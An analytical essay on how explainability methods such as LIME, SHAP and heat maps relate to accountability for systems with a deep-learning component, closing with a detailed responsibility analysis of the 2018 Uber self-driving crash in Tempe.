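# Explainability and accountability in systems with a deep learning component

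## What an explanation provides and what accountability requires

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers set up a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units connected by numbers called weights, and give it inputs for which they already know the right answer. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to those answers, which produces a trained model. Engineers don't write the rule the model uses to label a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and nobody can find it by reading the weights, because a single weight rarely represents anything a doctor would recognise.

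This opacity matters most in settings such as hospitals, banks and courts. People usually propose explainability as the remedy, meaning the degree to which people can find out, in terms they can use, why a model gave an output. Accountability, by contrast, is a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Writers often use the two words interchangeably. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for large language models, the deep learning models behind chatbots, and found accountability confused with explainability, transparency and legal liability.

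Talking about "the AI" as though it were one object adds to the confusion. A trained model is a component and affects nobody on its own. For a pneumonia model to affect a patient, there must also be a scanner, a screen, a rule for responding to alerts, someone on shift to notice them, and a hospital that has decided to pay for all this. Together these form a socio-technical system, meaning the model plus the machinery, people, organisations and rules that jointly produce an outcome.

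People and organisations have different roles in such a system. The maker is the company that developed the model or the product around it. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, here the hospital. The operator runs or supervises the system, like a technician in the imaging department, and the user is the person who acts on the output, here the doctor. The affected person is the patient, who bears the result but has no control over it. With chatbots, an intermediary company often adds the standing instructions, the document search and the interface. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this company the integrator.

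### How post-hoc explanations work

Engineers who want an intelligible model can replace a complex one with something simple enough to read, such as a short scoring sheet. This is the cleaner solution where it works, but Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that for images and text, a simple model of equal quality is hard to find and may not exist. The alternative is to keep the complex model and run a second program afterwards to produce an account of what the first one did, called a post-hoc explanation.

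LIME, one of the best-known programs for explaining a model's output, explains one decision at a time. Suppose a bank's model refuses Steve a loan. LIME generates many slightly altered versions of his application, with a bit more income or a bit less debt, and runs each through the bank's model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, a weighted sum of the inputs, counting the versions closest to Steve's real application most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and the bank can use them to tell Steve roughly how much more income would have got him the loan.

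The formula holds only for applicants similar to Steve. Another applicant, Stacey, could get quite different weights from the same model because, as Babic and colleagues point out, a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. The curve y = x², for example, has slope 2 at x = 1 and slope 6 at x = 3, so a measure of how much x matters at one point is wrong at the other.

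SHAP is based on an idea from game theory. Around 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the result of a joint effort among its participants. Each person's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob. If Alice calls the car, the fare is 10 dollars, and picking up Bob raises it to 20. If Bob calls, the fare starts at 15 dollars, and picking up Alice raises it to 20.

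| Order | Alice adds | Bob adds | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice calls, Bob joins | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Bob calls, Alice joins | $5 | $15 | $20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $7.50 | $12.50 | $20 |

Alice's share is (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob's is (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.50. The shares add up to the whole fare, and both passengers pay less than they would alone.

SHAP assigns each input a share of the model's output. If the inputs are income, debt and postcode, SHAP adds them to the calculation one at a time and credits each with the average change it makes across all possible orders. Until an input is added, the software fills its place with values from other people's records. Three inputs can be added in six orders, but twenty can be added in more than two quintillion, so SHAP estimates the averages.

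The taxi arithmetic shows that Bob pays more because the firm charges low-rated passengers more, but not whether the firm should do that or whether Bob deserved his rating. SHAP values have the same limit. They can show that a postcode contributed heavily to a refusal without settling whether a bank may use postcodes.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, an overlay that colours the parts of the picture that most affected the output. One common way to make it is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the model's score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter or darker. A doctor might see the lower left lung highlighted, but would have to guess whether the model reacted to the texture of the tissue, a rib or a smudge.

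Babic and colleagues call such after-the-fact accounts rationalisations because neither LIME nor SHAP reveals the model's inner workings. They would rather ask whether the model's use is justified. Their objection applies to current methods, and better ones may be developed, which raises the question of how much those would change.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

An influential definition of accountability comes from outside computing, in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted a way to check whether European Union officials actually answered to anybody. The definition requires an actor and a forum, which is the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

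Under this definition, a company that publishes a report only when it chooses to is not yet accountable, because it has no obligation to do so. Nor is a company that addresses the public at large, because the definition requires a particular forum. Scholars have disagreed about whether possible consequences belong in the definition. Bovens thinks they do, because without them the actor is merely passing on information. Bovens prefers the term "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress.

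A heat map lacks most of what this definition requires. It concerns an output rather than anyone's conduct. A doctor can look at it but cannot question it, and it cannot face consequences if it is wrong. Bovens makes a similar point about transparency in general, which gives a forum material but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. Kemper and Kolkman (2018) apply this point to algorithms in *Transparent to whom* and conclude that there is no accountability without a critical audience.

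Several audiences could demand an account of one missed pneumonia. The patient may sue. An inspectorate may ask how the hospital tested the software, and a disciplinary tribunal may ask whether the doctor met the standards of the profession. A patients' charity may press for a public report. If the hospital belongs to the state, a minister may have to answer in parliament. These match the five kinds of forum that Bovens lists (legal, administrative, professional, social and political), and each wants different information and applies its own criteria. For example, the heat map might interest the tribunal, but the inspectorate would probably rather see the purchasing file.

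Calling the model itself the accountable actor stretches the word "accountable" a long way. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports the view of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that software can be accountable without being blameworthy, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting a model repairs a product, but nobody has to give a justification, and the people who built, bought and used the model have still answered no questions. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, reject the idea on the grounds that an AI system cannot choose to act differently and that no legal system treats one as a person.

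Lechterman's own analysis is more useful. Accountability requires the parties to agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by what standard. It also requires the party who owes the account to be able to give it. Explainability can help that party give the account, but it does not settle the terms the parties must agree on.

### One model, two organisations

Suppose engineers did produce a perfect explanation. It would still depend on two things only, the model and the input. Call the model f and the input x. The output is f(x), and the explanation is some function E(f, x). (LIME and SHAP have settings too, but two organisations can choose the same ones.)

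Suppose two hospitals license the same pneumonia model. At the first, the model only reorders the queue, and a radiologist must read every scan within the hour. At the second, scans the model marks as clear go straight to the archive, under a policy that management chose and the head of department signed. The same patient, with the same scan, could go to either hospital. The model wrongly marks the scan as clear, and the patient goes home and gets worse.

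The output and the explanation are identical in both hospitals, but different people are answerable for the missed disease. At the first hospital, it is the radiologist who read the scan and missed the disease, or whoever gave that radiologist two hundred scans to read in a morning. At the second, no radiologist saw the scan, and the answerable person is the one who signed the policy. Since f and x are the same in both cases and the answerable party differs, no function of f and x, including an improved E, can identify that party.

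The definition of an explanation can be broadened to include the hospital's rules, and a decent investigator would cover them. But the material for that larger explanation comes from rotas, contracts, emails and testimony, and work on the model will not supply it.

An explanation can sometimes suggest who is at fault. Suppose the heat map highlights a metal marker that technicians place on the scans of bedridden patients, and the model has learned to rely on the marker instead of the lung. The maker may be at fault, but that depends on whether it had a duty to test for such shortcuts, whether it told hospitals to try the model on their own scans first, and whether this hospital did. We can use the explanation to find the defect, but we also need to know each party's duties to determine who should have caught it.

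In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) reach nearly the same conclusion by looking at how developers build models. Most developers take a large general-purpose model that a big company trained and released, such as the language model BERT, and adapt it to a narrow task. If harm follows, the blame may lie with the company that released the original model without stating the limits of its proper use, or with the company that adapted the model and ignored its limits. Cooper and colleagues write that an interpretable model may help a forum in such cases but is not sufficient for identifying who is accountable.

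### What explanations are good for

But forums need evidence, and explanations can provide good evidence. A claimant who says a faulty product caused an injury has to connect the fault to the injury, and the highlighted metal marker makes that connection in a way that an error rate cannot. It also raises a question about the maker's conduct, namely whether it ran this check before selling the model.

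Explanations also give people grounds for appeal. A bank customer who learns that a recorded late payment lowered their credit score can produce a receipt showing that they paid on time. Without the explanation, they would not know what to dispute.

In practice, engineers seem to benefit most from explanation methods. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used these methods, based on interviews with roughly 30 people. Most used them internally, as sanity checks and to find spurious correlations they could then remove. Few gave explanations to the people affected by their models. The obstacles they cited were privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good explanations in real time. Internal use is valuable because a repaired model harms fewer people, but it falls far short of making organisations answerable to the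 people their models affect.

Brookings describes how an algorithm in England set students' exam grades partly from their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The rule was easy to understand, and students who learned of it were furious and protested in cities around the country. The explanation gave them their grievance, but the government withdrew the grades because ministers had to answer to the public. In the American case *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, by contrast, the defendant faced a criminal risk score that lacked an explanation and might have been racially biased, and the court found that neither the missing explanation nor the possible bias breached due process.

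### Four ways of being responsible

Once a forum has its evidence, it will want to know who was responsible, and "responsible" has several meanings. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four and apply them to an imaginary collision at sea. An uncrewed cargo ship is under remote control from the shore. The operator sees a collision coming, but at that moment the connection drops and the ship switches to autonomous mode. Salt has caked its cameras, so the neural network that identifies obstacles cannot detect the vessel ahead. Several of that vessel's crew die in the collision.

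Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. An actor or event has it if it was a cause of the outcome, even if only one of dozens. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The salt, the lost connection, the network's failure and the manufacturer's decision to treat the system as safe all meet this test.

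Role-responsibility is what an actor is supposed to do, and it exists before anything goes wrong. It includes the tasks of a position and its moral and legal duties. For example, the owner has to keep the cameras clean, and the camera manufacturer has to allow for sea water. The collision-avoidance software also has a task, but it has no moral or legal duties.

Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Under the common law of negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers.

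Moral responsibility starts with authorship, which means that the actor was a cause of the outcome, could in practice have done otherwise, and could foresee what would follow. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. The remote operator could not steer a ship with a dead connection, so they are not morally responsible for failing to steer it. They may be to blame, though, if they could have warned the other crew and did not bother.

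These senses are distinct but depend on one another. A person must have been a cause to be liable or to blame, but being a cause is not enough for either. A faultless explanation of the ship's neural network would trace the error to a blurred image, which is one link in the causal chain. Whose job it was to wipe the lens is a question about roles, and anyone investigating the deaths would have to check the maintenance contracts to answer it.

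So a good deal rides on whether somebody assigned the roles sensibly beforehand. Porter and colleagues offer four criteria:

- The responsibility should be clear, because nobody can reliably perform a duty that nobody has properly described.
- It should suit the context, with effort going where the risk is. A designer whose system only has to survive extreme cold should not spend the budget on something else.
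- It should be achievable with the actor's abilities and support. Expecting a driver to take over an autonomous car instantly fails this one.
- It should not conflict with the actor's other duties, as when a manager tells an engineer to ship on time a product that the engineer is also supposed to make safe.

The third criterion is probably the one that organisations using deep learning breach most easily. It is much easier to write "a human will check the output" into a procedure than to give that human the time and information to check it. Porter and colleagues describe how the nearest person then tends to become a "liability sink", the easiest one to sue, or a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a wider failure. They cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and only the safety driver carried criminal liability. Explanations may make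 this worse, because a heat map on the screen makes it easier to claim that the doctor should have known.

### Whether anyone can answer for a machine that learns

All of this presupposes that some human had enough control to be responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias denied that anyone has enough control over machines that learn. A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs but nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility.

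Matthias's argument begins with ordinary machines. The maker writes a manual describing how the machine will behave. Giving the user this manual transfers control, and with it responsibility, as long as the machine behaves as described. For example, a user who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

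No manual can fully describe how a learning machine will behave. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to its building's traffic by trial and error, and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the building's manager gave no faulty command. In another example, a Mars vehicle that has learned from experience which ground is safe to cross drives into a hole. The programmer can fairly say that the algorithm was sound and that the fatal decision depended on data the vehicle collected after landing. Such errors are an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error. People cannot justly be blamed for what they cannot control, so Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which it will not do, or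 find a new way to deal with the resulting gap in responsibility.

If this is right, explainability does not close the gap, because the gap depends on what people could foresee and control before the accident, and a post-hoc explanation is produced only after it.

But the argument proves less than it seems to. Its strongest examples are machines that keep learning while in use, whereas the weights of many deep learning models stay fixed until someone decides to release an update. More importantly, a maker who cannot predict a particular error may still know that errors will happen, and how often. Matthias dismisses this objection on the grounds that 97 per cent of lifts running close to their best does not guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake. That is a fair point about blame for the single mistake, but it looks wrong about responsibility in general, because someone controls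 the decision to sell or install a machine with a known error rate. Matthias half concedes this by allowing that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Porter and colleagues separate them, so a gap in one need not be a gap in the other. Nobody may deserve blame for what the lift did on Tuesday, but the law can still make the owner pay for it, and a regulation can still give somebody the duty to watch the lift's behaviour and switch it off. Neither requires anyone to have foreseen what the lift did, but both require somebody to assign the duties in advance.

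### Why nobody steps forward, and where to look

Eight years before Matthias, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a less metaphysical account of why no one is held accountable for what computers do. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability, and Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since explained how each applies to machine learning.

The first barrier is the problem of many hands. One group frames the task and chooses the data, another trains the model, a third picks the best version, and a fourth monitors it in use, often with components built by others at every stage. A harmful bias can enter at any stage and grow in later ones, and an outsider may never find out whose decision introduced it. Cooper and colleagues insist, though, that tracing such harms is a technical challenge people can meet.

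Developers also like to treat bugs as inevitable and nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more credible, because statistical models make errors even when everyone has done their job. If a model detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy, its developers can attribute any cancer it misses to the expected 6 per cent error rate, even when careless work caused the miss.

The same figure can also be used to blame the computer, which is Nissenbaum's third barrier to accountability. People chose to accept the error rate when they decided that 94 per cent was good enough for use with patients, but treating it as just a property of the model hides that choice. Cooper and colleagues dislike even the phrase "accountable algorithms", because it implies that the algorithm is what should be held accountable. Explanations of models carry a similar risk, because time spent investigating why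 the network misread the scan leaves less time to examine why the hospital relied on it.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights in their software, but use click-through terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. They keep outside auditors away by calling the model a trade secret, and when something goes wrong they may say the user misused the product. Methods for explaining models don't address this. Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability, meaning a duty to compensate without proof of fault, for those best placed to prevent the harm. This would shift the financial burden away from victims even while it was still disputed who contributed to the harm. But a company could pay without explaining its conduct, so strict liability would provide only part of accountability as Bovens defines it.

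In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They doubt both parts of the common assumption that seeing into a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They propose looking across a system as well as inside it, at how its people, organisations and machines fit together. In the second hospital, that means reading the archive policy and asking who signed it, who warned against it, and who had the power to stop it once the first bad result came in.

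According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, organisations that use language models routinely fail to name anyone who must answer for them, keep no record showing how the system arrived at a particular output, and offer no set route for people who want a mistake put right. Explanation methods might help with the record, but someone with authority over the organisation has to name the accountable actor and define the route, preferably before any patients are scanned.

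## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving division had added its own automated driving system, so Uber both made and deployed the system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

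In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs, camera footage, phone records and interviews. The report gives a very full explanation of how a system with a deep learning component failed, but only one person faced criminal charges over the death.

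### What the car detected

Herzberg was crossing from the central median, on the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h). It had radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes several machine learning components that used data from these sensors to detect objects, classify them and predict their paths. The car's log shows what those components produced in the last few seconds before the crash.

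| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
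| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the way it predicted paths added to the problem. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal assigned according to the object's type. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of travelling along the lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

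Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object. At 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 seconds it therefore had no record of her movement and predicted that she would stand still. When a label lasted long enough to build a new history, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software used the goal to predict that she would move along the road. She was walking steadily across it, and a line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane, regardless of the labels.

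Even if the software had correctly classified the victim as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict that one would cross only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

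A post-hoc explanation of the classifier might have shown which features of the lidar data looked like a vehicle. The NTSB noted that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, but it did not trace why the label kept switching. It hardly needed to, since classifiers make mistakes and the rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed was an ordinary design choice. Uber later changed the software to keep that history and to allow for jaywalking. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

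### The second of "action suppression"

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of Herzberg, whom it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, her position had made that manoeuvre impossible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding a limit on deceleration or a limit on jerk, which is how quickly the braking builds up. The deceleration limit was 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, and the jerk limit was 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³).

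When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path. Uber called this action suppression. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert them when it began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, which may have added to the worry, although the NTSB did not make that connection.

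After the second had passed, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. A human driver who sees that a crash is unavoidable will still brake hard, because a slower impact does less damage. Uber designed the car not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, and relied on the operator to intervene.

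A situation counted as an emergency when the permitted braking could not prevent the crash. One second later, the car was almost 19 metres closer, so the permitted braking was even less adequate unless the hazard had moved, turned out to be false or left room to steer around it. In practice, action suppression left the operator to handle real emergencies without alerting her to them.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

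### Whether the car could have stopped

The logged speeds and Uber's limits allow a rough estimate of when the car could still have stopped. This idealised calculation assumes a steady initial speed and no delay from the computer or the brakes.

At a jerk of 5 m/s³, the car needs 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted deceleration. If its initial speed is v, it travels 1.4v − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 metres in that time, or about 1.4v − 2.3, and loses 4.9 m/s of speed. It then needs another (v − 4.9)² / (2 × 7) metres to stop.

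At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s). It needed roughly 42 metres to stop, about 25.6 metres while the braking built up and 16.2 metres after that.

| | 2.6 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 19.9 m/s | 19.3 m/s |
| Distance needed to stop within Uber's limits | about 42 m | about 40 m |
| Distance left | 48 to 50 m | 22 to 23 m |

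So when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, the car could still have stopped without exceeding its own limits. A delay of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds would have made that impossible. But the car did not need to stop completely, because any slowing would have given Herzberg more time to get clear. It kept its speed because the software had predicted that the bicycle would stay out of its way.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within its braking limits. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 times gravity on that road. Braking that hard, with no delay, would have stopped it in about 21 metres, just short of Herzberg.

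The same method suggests that if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within its limits, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit would have restricted braking for most of the remaining distance. Removing the one-second wait would therefore have done little by itself. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum deceleration, the estimated impact speed is about 23 mph. The wait and the gradual build-up of braking made sense as ways to avoid needless jolts, but together they left the car with almost no emergency braking.

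### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

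Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors. The car in the crash was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian and cyclist braking was designed to work. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

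Uber was able to solve the technical problems. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. Turning off Volvo's automatic braking would also have mattered less if Uber's software had matched it. Instead, Uber relied on the operator to brake where its software fell short.

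### One operator and a phone

Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. Company policy banned phone use. The inward-facing camera showed that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier lap, on the same stretch of road as the crash. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

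Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded events for Uber's engineers. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the drive. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

Her lawyers later argued instead that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The camera did not cover the place where investigators thought the phone was, so the footage cannot show what was on the screen. I think the streaming records make the board's version more likely, but they show only that the programme was playing.

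Either way, she was not watching the road, and she could have seen Herzberg if she had been. A widely shared video made the road look so dark that Herzberg seemed to appear from nowhere. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it much brighter. In a police test, an officer driving slowly in the same car could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

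The investigators called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in a supervisor's attention when a machine rarely fails. Research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring has found the same effect. It grows as the machine becomes more reliable, because a person who has watched a system succeed hundreds of times has little reason to expect a failure. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

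Complacency doesn't fully explain her inattention. The programme started playing at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she seems to have planned not to give the road her full attention, rather than just losing focus during a dull drive. The 73 uneventful trips may explain why that seemed safe to her, but it was still a choice.

### What Uber and Arizona left undone

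Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to a single operator. Uber said that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more cars. But the second person had also been able to watch the road, and their presence would have discouraged the operator from watching television.

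A camera in each car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It therefore knew that operators used their phones, and it could have found out how many. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

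Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The division also lacked a safety management system, a formal arrangement for finding risks, assigning people to control them and checking that the controls work. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg argued in a statement attached to the board's report that Uber had also become complacent, removing the second person from its test cars because testing was going so well.

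Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a person inside under the same rules as ordinary traffic. Uber did not have to apply for permission, describe its safety measures or explain how it would keep operators alert. The federal road safety regulator invited developers to submit safety assessments, but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received.

### Who had to answer

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency, and attributed all three to a weak safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

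Federal rules state that the board does not assign fault or blame, so its "probable cause" is not a verdict, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Calling one cause probable and the rest contributing is also a matter of presentation. In the sense of causal responsibility that Porter and colleagues use, the discarded tracking history was as much a cause as the phone use, because the crash would not have happened if either had been absent.

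Prosecutors reached a decision on Uber more than eight months before the full NTSB report came out. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with the company, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but she gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review.

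Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", according to NHPR. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash had been only a matter of time. Landsberg's statement partly supports him, since it describes the crash as predictable and avoidable.

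Vasquez's plea settled her guilt without a trial, and no court ever considered Uber's. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which discusses the crash as a teaching example, therefore overstates the outcome when it says the courts found the driver fully at fault and completely exonerated Uber. The company reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019) and did not admit liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed chance to test how civil liability applies to such systems.

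Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and the company later closed its Tempe operation. But Uber never had to justify its conduct to a forum that could also impose consequences. The NTSB got a detailed account from Uber but could only make recommendations. The governor could stop the tests but acted before the investigation had established what went wrong. Prosecutors could have taken the company to court but chose not to. Bovens's definition of accountability requires an account, a judgement and possible consequences within one relationship, and only Vasquez faced all three together.

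### Mapping the responsibilities

Ryan and colleagues propose diagrams for such cases that show the responsibility of others as well as that of the last person in the chain. The diagrams combine statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Arrows show whether the responsibility is causal, moral, legal or part of a role. The diagrams also show resources passing between actors, such as a collision warning.

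The Tempe analysis uses two diagrams, one of the roles before the crash and one of what went wrong. The second was made by checking each task against a list of guidewords such as "missing", "late", "insufficient" and "overloaded". Uber's risk analysis and safety culture were insufficient, as was the operator's monitoring. The system's warning and the operator's intervention were both late.

The diagram is useful because it links these failures. Poor risk analysis led to a system that warned too late, which left more for the operator to do. Uber also underestimated operator complacency and did not check whether Vasquez was doing that work. The diagram therefore shows risk passing from the company to Vasquez, even though nobody had explicitly decided to give it to her. The accompanying table lists her guilty plea under liability and marks Uber's failures in monitoring, risk analysis, braking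 and safety culture as "not tested".

Some of the model's judgements are debatable. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because staff were under heavy pressure to deliver and discouraged from raising concerns. That might excuse an individual engineer, but it is a poor excuse for Uber, which controlled how its staff were treated. The difficulty arises because the model treats the company as a single actor. They had to model it this way because public documents do not name the people who made the decisions. This is the problem of many hands again, and a diagram can only show where the names are missing.

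They also acknowledge that they built the model knowing the outcome. Spotting the weakness in the operator's role before the crash would have been a harder test, but the four criteria that Porter and colleagues propose for assigning a role suggest that someone could have done so.

The duty to watch the road and the ban on phones were both clear, although Uber had put the ban in a general policy booklet that operators did not sign. How much depended on the operator may have been less clear. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Vasquez, the operator, believed that an automatic braking system was on when Uber had disabled it. But the NTSB found that she had been trained in how the system worked and ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor.

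The criterion of **fit with the context** is met when effort goes where the risk is. Uber relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency but put little effort into checking that she was paying attention. The car also did not alert her when an emergency began.

**Achievability.** The operator could have looked up and braked for Herzberg, as the estimate of 2 to 4 seconds shows, but staying ready to do so for hours was harder. Uber allowed up to four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to hold their hands and feet over the controls for long periods. The research on complacency suggests that many people would eventually fail.

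**Freedom from conflict.** The operator had to watch the road and also look at the tablet to record events, and these duties conflicted. That conflict did not cause this crash, because Vasquez was not using the tablet. But if her lawyers were right that she was reading staff messages, a similar conflict might have contributed.

The design of the operator's role had obvious weaknesses, which Uber could have found by asking what would happen if an operator stopped watching the road. This supports a serious criticism of Uber, but it does less to excuse Vasquez, because she could have done the task she failed at that night.

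### Crumple zone or plain fault

Porter and colleagues apply the phrase "moral crumple zone" to operators like Vasquez. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses it for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the technology at the operator's expense, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

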